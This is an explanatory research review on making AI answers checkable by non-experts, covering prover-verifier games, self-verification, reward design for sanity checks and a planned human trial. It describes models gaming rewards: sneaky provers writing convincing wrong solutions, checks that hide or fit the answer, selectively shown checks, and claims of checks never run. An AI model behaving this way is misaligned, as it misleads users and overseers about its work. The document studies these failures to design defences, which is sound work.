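OpenAI reports that the checkable prover kept only about half of the accuracy gain that the model got from training for correctness alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) say the checkable prover solved roughly 60 percent of problems, compared with 80 percent for the model trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss the *legibility tax*.

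Some of the accuracy lost in this training may come from having the model work out the answer in the same text that it shows to the verifier, because pressure to write clearly can interfere with solving the problem. Kirchner and colleagues proposed using one model to find the answer and another to turn its working into a legible justification.

Kim and Lee built a version of this. They trained a *solver* for accuracy alone, left it unchanged, and then trained a *translator* to rewrite its solutions for a smaller verifier while keeping the solver's answers. A sneaky version of the translator wrote convincing solutions with wrong answers. Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness so that the verifier has to accept solutions with correct answers, but the prover doesn't have to be right every time. This makes more sense for real models, whose correct solutions can be easy to check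 even if they get other problems wrong.

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for accuracy | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The design nearly guarantees this, because the reward penalised any change to the answer. Combining the two jobs may not be the only reason the ordinary game's accuracy was low. Kim and Lee point out that its prover also had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

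Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, which is the more important question. They describe the later translations as generally shorter and more structured. In their example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. Before training, the translation calculated 3 × 42 = 126, then 42 + 126 = 168. By round 8, it gave 42 and 126 and then the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translation from the same round also gave 42 and 126, but its answer was 126.

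The two versions therefore show the same calculations and differ only in the final number. Both leave out the addition, the one step that would have shown a reader why 168 is right and 126 is wrong. A solution can thus become shorter and satisfy a small verifier while losing the step a person would most want to check, though one example can't show how often this happens.

The translator also has to handle the solver's wrong answers, which make up 43 percent of the total. Kim and Lee note in their proof that, in the theoretical version of the game, the faithful translator then has the same task as the sneaky one, which is to trick the verifier into accepting a wrong answer. In the experiment, they did penalise convincing translations of wrong answers, but they always penalised less convincing ones more. A less convincing translation lost 2 points, while a convincing one lost the number of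 standard deviations by which its score exceeded the average, which can't be more than about 1.7 in groups of four. The translator therefore had little incentive to make a wrong solution look doubtful.

This would be a serious flaw for a lay user. Reflect-and-rephrase, the rewriting method that Zhu and colleagues tested, also keeps the original answer, but it is meant to bring out the doubtful steps. Rewarding a translator more when the verifier rejects its translations of wrong answers could train it to do something similar, but that would be a different experiment.

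### Whether weaker models can use the reasoning

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured legibility without training anything. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, cut it off at various points, and had two much weaker models finish the problem. They call the weaker models' average accuracy across the cut-off points *transfer utility*. If the weaker models got 30 percent of problems right with a quarter of the reasoning, 50 percent with half, 70 percent with three quarters and 90 percent with all of it, the score would be 60 percent. The real measurements used many more cut-off points.

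Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, more accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81 percent, but ranked eleventh on transfer utility. It may skip steps that a weaker reader needs. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception to the pattern, with the third-highest accuracy and the highest transfer utility.

Being able to continue someone's reasoning is different from being able to find a mistake in it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore also asked weak models to judge reasoning that was sometimes wrong, including some with planted errors. The results depended on the subject:

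- On competition mathematics, higher transfer utility went with better error detection. The weak models caught a larger share of the errors, and more of the solutions they flagged were really wrong.
- On logic puzzles from a law school admission test, with planted errors, more of the flagged solutions were wrong, but the weak models caught no larger a share of the errors.
- On graduate-level science questions, there was no reliable benefit once the researchers allowed for the length of the reasoning.

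Roytburg and colleagues attribute the last result to the weak models not knowing facts that the science questions require. Lay users miss Error D for the same reason.

Developers can also train for transfer directly. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when another model can take over its unfinished reasoning and reach the right answer. The trained models became more accurate and needed fewer training steps to match the usual method. This suggests that models can produce reasoning useful to other models without losing accuracy, but, as Roytburg and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the reasoning became more legible. They also tested three reward models of a kind that developers use in training, two general ones and one that scores individual steps. The scores reflected almost nothing about transfer utility beyond what correctness explained.

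None of this work tested people, and reasoning that helps a weak model can be a burden for a person. Longer reasoning tended to score higher on transfer utility. The second-place model averaged 5,716 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, and few users would read that much to check one answer.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found a similar conflict. They trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning for questions about the timing of events. Three of the four performed best after training on the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. But among 100 people who each rated one kind of reasoning, those who read DeepSeek-R1's found it the hardest to follow. They gave it 3.46 out of 5 for being able to follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.84 for reasoning that a program had assembled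 from the relevant facts. The study didn't test whether people caught errors, and its models learned from the reasoning rather than checking it. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that small models and people need the same things.

### What the method does for sanity checks

The verifier gives one score to the whole solution, so the prover is rewarded for including a sanity check, such as writing out units or trying a limiting case, only if it raises that score. The published helpful solutions are plain step-by-step explanations. Kirchner and colleagues' result is therefore evidence about legibility and only indirectly about sanity checks.

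The game does have one feature that would be useful for training checks, which is that it can teach the verifier to ignore vacuous ones. Suppose the prover learns to add "the answer is in seconds, as expected" to every solution, and the verifier scores those solutions higher. The check is vacuous because all four wrong kettle answers pass it. The sneaky prover would add the same sentence to its wrong solutions, and after retraining, the verifier would no longer raise scores for it. A reward for individual checks could use the same idea.

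The sneaky prover's solutions also show that a small model and a person can miss different errors. Kirchner et al. and OpenAI published several examples, including these three from round 3 of training.

| Problem | Right answer | Sneaky answer | A check that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| How old is Shawna's father? | 45 | 75 | A fifth of 75 is 15, and a third of 15 is 5, but Aliya is 3. |
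| A tree gives 75 logs. How many trees does Bart need to burn 5 logs a day from 1 November to 28 February? | 8 | 17 | Seventeen trees would last 255 days, but the period is about 120 days. |
| Paint costs $50 a gallon, and a gallon covers 400 square feet. Two people share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. How much does each pay? | $75 | $100 | Paying $100 each would buy four gallons, but three cover 1,200 square feet. |

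The verifier gave high scores to the wrong solutions about the logs and the paint. The solution about the logs includes the claim that November has 11 days, which most people would notice if they read that line. Both wrong answers also fail a quick check that requires only the question and the answer. These examples show that a solution can satisfy a trained verifier and still fail a check that an ordinary person could carry out. They don't show that users would find the check themselves, because it is easy to find one when you already know the error.

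A person can also fail at a check that would be trivial for a program. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends completeness and soundness to a human verifier who makes mistakes. In its model, the user asks for a series of checks and rejects the claim as soon as one fails. If a false claim passes each check at most 40 percent of the time, whatever happened in earlier checks, it passes five in a row at most about 1 percent of the time. But a true claim can also fail if the AI responds badly or the user makes a mistake. If both do their part in 97 percent of checks, a true claim is guaranteed to pass all five only about 86 percent of the time (0.97⁵). Adding checks therefore catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones, and it tires the user. Zhang and colleagues tested a related procedure only with language models in both roles, so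 the percentages for real people are unknown.

Their analysis also shows why it matters who chooses the check. In one example, an organiser tests a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by checking one requirement, picked at random, against the records. If one of 50 requirements is violated, the organiser has only a 2 percent chance of finding it, but the model can't lower that chance because it can't predict the random choice. A model that attaches a sanity check to its own answer may pick a test that the answer passes, as o1 did in the engineering course. A developer could reduce this problem by fixing the kinds of check in advance or by letting the user choose the case.

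Another option is a checker that the model can't influence. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work on "self-proving models", in which a model learns to convince a fixed verifier that researchers wrote by hand. The model can't exploit writing style to persuade such a verifier, but someone has to write one for each type of problem. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) keep the learned verifier and let it exchange messages with one or more provers. They tested this on a toy version of the wiring-diagram problem and on judging whether programs are correct, but neither task involved lay users.

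All the training described here also needs known answers. Without them, the researchers couldn't tell which solutions to reward or teach the verifier which ones were wrong. These answers are easy to get for grade-school mathematics and much programming. Many questions in law and medicine have no answer key, and experts who could write one are expensive. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on subjects with known answers would also write more legible solutions in other subjects, but they trained on only one set of problems and didn't test this.

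## Training models to write checks that separate right answers from wrong ones

A developer could reward checks that separate right answers from wrong ones, instead of scoring whole solutions as prover-verifier training does. This requires models that can carry out such checks, and the evidence on whether they can is mixed.

### How well models carry out checks

Models can check units well if they have a reference to check against. In *AI Buckingham*, Cheng, Zhang and He (2026) describe a system that searches data for physical laws. Before the search starts, a language model reads a description of the problem, picks out the relevant quantities and states the dimensions of each (speed, for example, is length divided by time). A second model checks these against definitions from a reference list of 247 physical quantities. If it finds a conflict, the first model gets one chance to revise its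 answer. Cheng and colleagues ran this step 200 times with each of three small models, using ten physics problems in two wordings.

| Model | Successes before revision | Successes after revision | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 73 | 178 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 164 | 194 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 193 | 197 | 2.0 |

The gain gets smaller further down the table mainly because the stronger models made fewer mistakes before revision. Revision fixed about 83 percent of the failed trials for each of the two weaker models, and four of the seven for GPT-5 mini.

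GPT-5 mini did all the checking, so the weaker models had help from a stronger one. Only GPT-5 mini checked its own work, and it could look things up while doing so. In the problem about a magnetic generator, it had taken η to mean magnetic diffusivity, and it changed this to electrical resistivity after retrieving the definition. The results are therefore evidence for checking against an outside source, which is also needed to catch error D in the kettle problem. They provide little evidence about a model that only rereads its own working.

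The checker also raised false alarms. On one problem, the models got every dimension right on the first attempt, but six of the 60 trials still failed because the checker's own corrections or citations didn't pass the system's consistency tests.

Skill at checking units is less useful if models seldom get units wrong. In *CMPhysBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 520 problems about the physics of solids and liquids, many at graduate level, and had GPT-4o sort most of the models' errors by cause. Fewer than 2 percent were unit errors. The most common cause was a wrong concept or physical model, which accounted for 66.5 percent of GPT-4o's errors and 56.3 percent of DeepSeek-V3's, but less than 35 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. A wrong concept can also leave the units wrong, so a unit check might catch more than 2 percent of the errors, but most of them probably need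 a different check.

A special case can expose a wrong concept, but someone has to choose the case, and Lu and colleagues doubt that models do this well unprompted. In their example, a physicist studying a system of interacting particles might begin by setting the interaction to zero, because the simpler problem has a known solution. A model can do this when instructed, but it needs more skill to propose the step itself.

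### Whether self-checks change the answer

Reasoning models already do a lot of checking before they answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight of them on five sets of mathematics problems, examining how the reasoning after a model's first answer affected that answer. More than 90 percent of the later passages confirmed it, and for most models fewer than 2 percent replaced a wrong answer with a right one. This extra reasoning took up 17 to 48 percent of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

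Checks should confirm right answers, so a high rate of confirmation doesn't prove that the checks are bad. The share of wrong answers they catch matters more. Suppose a model's first answer is right 70 percent of the time and further reasoning raises that to 73 percent. The reasoning has then fixed about one in ten of the wrong answers, after subtracting any right answers it made wrong.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, found a similar pattern when models recheck steps in the middle of a solution. GPT-5 classified 85 to 95 percent of these rechecks as confirming the earlier result. Long and colleagues then built a system that skips a recheck if similar ones have rarely found errors. It shortened the reasoning by up to 20 percent with about the same accuracy. In both studies, models did more of this checking on easier problems, so a long series of checks doesn't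 show that the model checked where checking was most needed. A user learns little from "I have checked this" unless the model's checks fail when its answers are wrong.

Even a weak check can help a model that can try again. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves this for a simplified problem, provided the checker doesn't accept too many wrong steps or reject too many right ones. In the simplest case, where the model redoes a single step until the step passes, the check only has to reject wrong steps more often than right ones.

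### Instructions and examples

The easiest way to get checks from a model is to ask for them, and the wording seems to matter. Pang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Physics Reasoner*, gave models two short checklists for physics problems. With the first, the model checks whether it has found every known quantity, converted it to standard units and kept directions separate from sizes. With the second, it checks whether the formulas suit the problem, whether any constants are mixed up, and whether the result is in the required unit. On 73 textbook problems, GPT-4-turbo responded to three kinds of instruction as follows.

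| Instruction | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Correct your answer | 0% | 6.3% |
| Criticise your answer, then improve it | 8.7% | 26.0% |
| Go through the checklists | 16.7% | 3.9% |

With so few problems, each percentage is based on a handful of answers. Some of the results also contradict each other. Pang and colleagues report that the plain instruction to correct the answer reduced accuracy on these problems from 63.0 to 24.7 percent, which couldn't happen if it made only 6.3 percent of the right answers wrong. GPT-4-turbo is also long out of date. Still, the comparison gives some reason to name particular mistakes instead of asking for a general review. Pang and colleagues kept the lists short because too many instructions distracted the models.

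These checklists were for the model's own use. For a lay user, a developer could instruct the model to write one test that takes less than a minute, name the everyday fact the test depends on, and state a result that would show the answer is wrong. The last requirement helps prevent vacuous checks, which an answer cannot fail.

A developer could also fine-tune a model on examples of good checks. A training experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests that many of these examples should show a check failing and the model going back to find the mistake. They trained two models on reasoning cut off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. The models trained on the longest reasoning were about 4 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Almost all of that gain (3.75 points) came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections.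 Every example ended with the right answer, so the models may have seen few checks that failed.

### Units and conservation laws as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many solutions, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring solutions more likely. Several research groups have included physics checks in the score.

*Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) compared two rewards for training an 8-billion-parameter model. The first depended only on whether the final answer was right. The second added partial credit for formatting, matching units, well-formed formulas and consistency with conservation laws, such as the rule that energy can't be created. With the first reward, the model scored 8.9, 4.9 and 6.4 percentage points higher on three sets of open-ended problems and 0.7 points lower on a fourth.

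Yang's explanation is that partial credit matters only when it changes the ranking of attempts at the same problem, and that it mostly reranks wrong answers. Suppose a model makes errors A, C and D in three attempts at the kettle problem. The plain reward gives all three zero. A reward with credit for units gives C and D more than A, so training makes them more likely. A lay user would then be worse off, because a unit check wouldn't catch the remaining errors.

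The comparison used one training run for each reward. Repeated runs with the plain reward varied widely on the problem set with the 8.9-point gap, so that gap is uncertain. They varied much less on the sets with gaps of 4.9 and 6.4 points. Yang didn't test the four kinds of credit separately, so the credit for formatting could have caused most of the harm.

Other experiments help explain when such rewards work. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026), models write programs that solve the equations of physics. When the reward depended only on whether a program produced valid output, 58 percent of first attempts at familiar kinds of problem succeeded. Adding a reward for accuracy raised this to 71 percent, although the share of programs that ran properly stayed about the same. Running properly was too easy a test because a program can do so and still give the wrong solution.

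A developer can also make passing a check a condition for any reward. *SymbolicLM* (2026) describes a model that learns to find formulas. A formula with inconsistent units gets zero, however well it fits the data, and one with consistent units is scored on its accuracy. A wrong formula therefore gets no credit merely for having consistent units. By contrast, the grading instructions in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) include separate marks for the right principle and the right unit, and error D would earn both.

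Extra rewards sometimes help. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) adds one reward for choosing the right physical law and another for applying it consistently. Either one, combined with a reward for the right answer, beat every other method in the comparison. The consistency reward helped more on difficult problems with long derivations, and the law reward helped more when the main difficulty was choosing the law. Both address kinds of error that Wang and colleagues found to be common, whereas a reward for consistent units addresses a rare one.

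These rewards all train a model to give answers that pass checks, not to write checks for a reader. A model that has learned to pass a particular check will make fewer of the errors that the check can catch.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The AI company DeepSeek has trained a model to assess its own proofs accurately. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded the model for accurate assessments as well as for good proofs.

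A verifier, which Shao and colleagues had trained on experts' grades, gives each proof a grade *s* of 0, 0.5 or 1. The model gives its own proof a grade *s′*, and a further score *m* measures whether the flaws it describes are real and justify that grade. If the response has the required format, then

$$\text{reward} = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m.$$

If the model's description of the proof is otherwise sound (*m* = 1), the rewards are as follows.

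| Proof | Model's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.00 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.76 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.24 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 |

The model gets more reward for admitting a mistake than for hiding it, but much less than for writing a correct proof. This encourages honesty without encouraging the model to fail on purpose.

Shao and colleagues added the score *m* because they noticed during training that the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade for an invented reason. They had experts rate the verifier's criticisms and used those ratings to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the criticisms are true. After they added its score to the reward, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's grades for proofs stayed as accurate as before. They measured this improvement with the meta-verifier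 too, so part of it may only reflect that the verifier had learned what the meta-verifier scores highly.

The finished model solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and experts graded its proofs. When it didn't fully solve a competition problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. It also produced better proofs when it could assess and revise them several times. Self-checks can therefore find errors as well as confirm answers if training rewards them for being accurate.

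*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also trains a model to criticize proofs, using a meta-verifier to reward criticisms that agree with those of experts. The system accepts a proof only if it judges the proof correct in all of eight separate readings. It judged proofs better than GPT-5.5 did. As with any series of checks, requiring eight passes can also cause the system to reject more correct proofs.

An honest assessment of an olympiad proof doesn't help lay users much, because they can't follow the proof or the criticism. But a developer could use the same principle to train a model to write simpler checks.

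### A reward for the check itself

The reward described here is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that it works. It is the share of right answers that pass the check, minus the share of wrong answers that pass, minus a charge for the user's time:

$$\text{reward} = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong}) - \lambda t,$$

where *t* is the time the check takes and λ is the charge per minute. Before the charge, this equals the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. Medical statisticians use the same difference, which they call Youden's index, to rate diagnostic tests.

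A check that passes 99 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones scores 0.59 before the deduction for the user's time. A check that passes everything or rejects everything scores 0 before the deduction. If the model can also offer no check, for a reward of 0, a check that passes everything scores less than no check because it takes the user's time.

The four errors in the kettle problem can serve as a small test set. If the right answer passes every check, the scores before the charge are as follows.

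| Check | Errors it catches | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The answer has "seconds" written after it | none | 0 |
| Doubling the power halves the time | A | 0.25 |
| Water already at 100 °C takes no time | C | 0.25 |
| The time is between 1 and 20 minutes | A and B | 0.50 |
| The answer, put back with a heat capacity from a reference table, heats the water to 100 °C | all four | 1.00 |

The time penalty can change which check scores higher. Suppose λ is 0.1 per minute. A two-minute check that passes 99 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones scores 0.39. A half-minute check that passes 99 percent and 50 percent scores 0.44, so the model would learn to write the quicker one. Until researchers have timed people doing the checks, a developer could penalize each calculation the user has to do and each fact they have to look up.

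The simple difference gives both rates equal weight, which is a weakness when most answers are right. Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers are wrong. A check with a catch rate of 70 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent scores 0.65. Compared with the check that scores 0.59, it catches 50 more wrong answers but rejects 380 more right ones. That trade may be worthwhile for drug doses but not for recipes, so a developer can adjust the weights to fit the use.

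### Where the wrong answers come from

To calculate this reward, a developer needs right and wrong answers to the same question. A program can produce the wrong ones by changing one thing in a correct solution, such as an operation, a unit, an input or a constant, and recalculating every step that follows. The developer then knows the error in each wrong answer and can see which errors a check misses.

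The mix of planted errors determines which checks score well. If a quarter of them involved units, the model would learn to write a lot of unit checks. If Wang and colleagues' figures hold for the questions people ask, many of those checks would catch almost nothing in real use. Each type of planted error should therefore be about as common as it is in the model's own answers, and some of the wrong answers should be the model's real mistakes.

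Wrong answers must also look like right ones. If the planted errors always led to long decimals, a check for round numbers would score well without testing anything relevant. The prover-verifier experiments suggest that training a model to produce convincing wrong answers could help reveal such shortcuts.

During training, a program or a small model has to carry out each check in place of the user. It should see only the question, the answer and the check. The check should rely only on arithmetic and facts that a lay user would know or could look up. Otherwise, training would reward checks that work only for someone with knowledge the user lacks.

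### Ways to earn the reward without a useful check

A model could score well by solving the problem and hiding the result in the check, such as "the time should be close to 251 seconds". This check rejects all four kettle errors, but the user can't tell where the number comes from. If the model makes error C while writing the check, it will write "close to 314 seconds", which passes the wrong answer and rejects the right one. Training should therefore include many questions that the model often gets wrong, so that a hidden answer frequently scores below zero.

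A model can also game the check by adjusting an estimate until it fits the answer. If it has already answered 314 seconds, it can easily write that a full kettle usually takes about five minutes to boil. To prevent this, a developer can have the model write the check, including which results would pass, before it sees any answer. Cheng and colleagues take a similar precaution by leaving the model's proposed dimensions out of the search when their system looks up the definition of a quantity.

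A special case needs a slightly different procedure because it tests the method as well as the answer. The model can still state the case and the expected result in advance, for example that water already at 100 °C should need no heating time. A separate program then puts the new starting temperature into the solution's formula, so the model can't correct the formula unnoticed.

Running the check in separate code also solves the problem of models reporting checks they never did. A model can write "the units agree" without comparing any units, and a reward based only on the text is the same whether or not it compared them. A program can record what it ran and print the result, even when the check fails.

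Even good checks can become nearly useless if the model shows only those that pass. Suppose a model writes five independent checks, each of which passes 99 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, then shows the user one that passed. A wrong answer passes at least one of the five about 92 percent of the time, and a right answer almost always does. The score, which is the difference between the two pass rates, falls from 0.59 to about 0.08, even though everything the model shows is true. The check that o1 attached to its faulty circuit design also truthfully described conditions that the design happened to meet. The system should therefore show every check the model wrote in advance, or have the model commit to one before it answers.

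### Why user approval is an unsafe reward

The proposed reward falls when users accept wrong answers. It would be much simpler to reward a model whenever users accept its answer or say they found the check helpful, but that would also reward the model when they accept a wrong answer.

Rewarding a model for user approval would train it to write checks that reassure users without helping them catch errors. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and a good check leads users to accept 99 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones. They then accept about 93 percent of all answers. A reassuring check that tests nothing would earn more reward because users would accept every answer.

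In 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues, training models on human judgments or preferences made evaluators accept more of the models' wrong answers. Those models are now old, but the 2026 results of Zhu and colleagues on preference optimization suggest that the problem remains.

Users' decisions can still be useful for training on questions whose answers the developer knows. The model should be rewarded when a user accepts a right answer and penalized when a user accepts a wrong one. Collecting these questions and having users actually carry out the checks is too slow and expensive for most of the training. It is more practical to train with programs and small models as the checkers, then use a smaller number of human decisions to correct the reward where people and the automatic checkers disagree.

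## How to test whether checks help non-experts

Nobody seems to have tested sanity checks on lay users yet. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of how people respond to AI advice, and none of them tests a unit check, a size check or back-substitution. The closest is the maze study, in which people could trace the AI's path. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 23 people using a system that translates students' proofs into a formal language, checks them and gives the result in ordinary words. But the software does the checking rather than the user, and it checks students' reasoning instead of an AI's answer.

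### Five groups

In a trial of checks, all participants would decide whether to accept each of several answers from the same set, half of which are wrong. Researchers would randomly assign participants to five groups that differ only in what comes with the answer. For the kettle answer with error C, the groups might see the following.

| Group | What comes with "314 seconds" |
|---|---|
| Answer alone | Nothing |
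| Explanation | The worked solution |
| Reported check | "Checked: water already at 100 °C takes no time to heat." |
| Completed check | "How long should water already at 100 °C take?" After the user replies, the solution's result for that case: 314 seconds |
| Vacuous check | "Convert 314 seconds to minutes and back. Do you get 314?" |

If people who complete the check catch more errors than people who see the answer alone, the check may have exposed the errors, or doing any small task may have made people slow down and look again. Comparing the completed check with the vacuous check distinguishes these explanations, because both take a little work but only the first tests the answer. Comparing the vacuous check with the answer alone shows whether the mere appearance of checking reassures people.

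Comparing the completed check with the reported one shows whether it matters who takes the last step. A reported check takes only a second to read, so half of the vacuous group should get an equally short reported version, such as "Checked: 314 seconds converts to minutes and back." The explanation group represents what chatbots already do. Comparing it with the answer-only group shows whether reasons help people judge or only persuade them, and comparing it with the completed-check group shows whether developers would do better to offer a check instead.

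The reported check is hard to test because the report in the table is false, and a system that really ran the check would have corrected error C first. Researchers can show users the false report and measure how many accept the answer, which is realistic for models that claim to have run checks they never ran. To measure a product, it is better to start from all the wrong answers a model produces, let the system remove those that fail the check, and count how many of the original errors users accept.

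### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates better judgment from a general rise in suspicion. In this theory, each answer gives the reader some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong answers give more on average, but the amounts overlap, and the reader rejects any answer for which the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the averages for wrong and right answers, measured in units of their spread. *Response bias*, written *c*, describes where the reader sets the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives formulas for both:

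$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{catch rate}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\right].$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50 percent, 0.39 for 65 percent and −1.28 for 10 percent. A reader who rejects the same share of right and wrong answers has a d′ of 0. A higher *c* means the reader needs more evidence before rejecting an answer.

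Suppose people who see only the answer catch 50 percent of errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Two checks each raise the catch rate to 65 percent.

| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | *c* | Correct judgments if half the answers are wrong | Correct judgments if one in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 | 70% | 86% |
| Check 1 | 65% | 25% | 1.06 | 0.14 | 70% | 74% |
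| Check 2 | 65% | 10% | 1.67 | 0.45 | 77.5% | 87.5% |

Check 1 makes people more suspicious and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they had kept a d′ of 1.28 and only lowered their threshold until they rejected 25 percent of right answers, they would have caught about 73 percent of the wrong ones, instead of the 65 percent they caught with Check 1. Accuracy in a balanced test doesn't show this decline because it is 70 percent with or without the check. Check 2 improves people's judgment.

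The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence for right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width, so researchers should publish both rates alongside d′. The formula also fails when either rate is 0 or 100 percent, because *z* is then infinite. This can happen in a small test, since someone who judges only eight wrong answers may well catch them all. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a standard correction that turns 8 out of 8 into 8.5 out of 9, or 94 percent.

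Sensitivity and response bias can also change together. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a review, describes an experiment by Pak and colleagues in which people using a polite chatbot were better at detecting false answers than people using a neutral one, but also had a more conservative response bias. The catch rate alone would not have separated the two effects.

### How many people the trial needs

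Suppose researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50 to 65 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of judgments of wrong answers that each group needs is about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.65 \times 0.35)}{(0.65-0.50)^2} \approx 166,$$

or 170 with a slightly more cautious formula. This assumes independent judgments, but one person's judgments tend to resemble each other because some people are more careful than others. If the correlation within a person is 0.1 and each person judges eight wrong answers, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, to 289 judgments. That is about 36 people per group, or 180 for the whole trial. Longer sessions would help only up to a point, since each group would need at least 17 people however many answers each one judged.

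These numbers are for a single comparison. If the researchers plan four comparisons and divide the 5 percent significance level among them, they need about 50 people per group. They should also draw the answers from a large pool of questions, because a result based on the same eight errors might not hold for other errors.

Small changes in the false alarm rate take far more people to detect. If everyone also judges eight right answers, 36 people per group are enough to detect a rise from 10 to 25 percent, but a rise from 10 to 15 percent takes about 146. The smaller rise would still matter in use. If ten of 100 answers are wrong, raising the catch rate from 50 to 65 percent catches 1.5 more errors on average, while raising the false alarm rate from 10 to 15 percent rejects 4.5 more right answers.

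### Which errors, and how many

When researchers plant the errors, they know what is wrong with each answer and can predict which checks should expose it. A unit check should help people catch errors in units but not errors that leave the units correct. If people catch more of both, they have probably become more suspicious in general. If they catch fewer of the second kind, seeing the answer pass the check has reassured them. Results for each type of error are therefore more informative than an overall average, but they require a larger trial, because someone who judges eight wrong answers split evenly among four types sees only two of each.

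Researchers who plant errors in answers may unintentionally choose ones that suit their checks. Someone who hasn't seen the errors should write the checks, and some of the wrong answers should contain mistakes a model made on its own.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used natural errors. The researchers, then mostly at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from responses by the company's Gemini models and asked online raters whether each was accurate. In one round, nine groups got different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker, and a tenth group worked without it. The main results are for the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

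| Help from the fact-checker | Raters correct when the fact-checker was right | Raters correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | about 86% | significantly lower than with no help |

Showing people only the evidence helped when the fact-checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped more when it was right but misled people when it was wrong. This is some of the best available evidence on whether to give users what they need to check an answer or tell them the result of the check, although it concerns looking up facts, not sanity checks.

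A test in which half the answers are wrong is efficient, but it probably overstates how many errors people would catch in ordinary use. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When only 10 percent were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 percent of them on average. When cancerous cells were more common, the students missed fewer but raised more false alarms, a pattern psychologists call the *prevalence effect*.

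Feedback can have a similar influence. Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. The platform mixes images with known answers into the unlabelled ones and tells people whether they judged the known ones correctly. The proportion of unlabelled images that were cancerous was always one in five. When half of the known images were cancerous, instead of one in five, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. A trial of checks should therefore tell participants how they are doing only if the real assistant would.

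Realistic error rates make a trial much longer. If one answer in 20 is wrong, each participant has to judge 160 answers to see eight wrong ones. A sensible plan is to run a balanced trial to find which checks improve sensitivity, then test the best one at a realistic error rate. Making nearly all the answers wrong, as Zhou and colleagues did, leaves too few right ones to measure false alarms well.

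### Who takes part and how long they get

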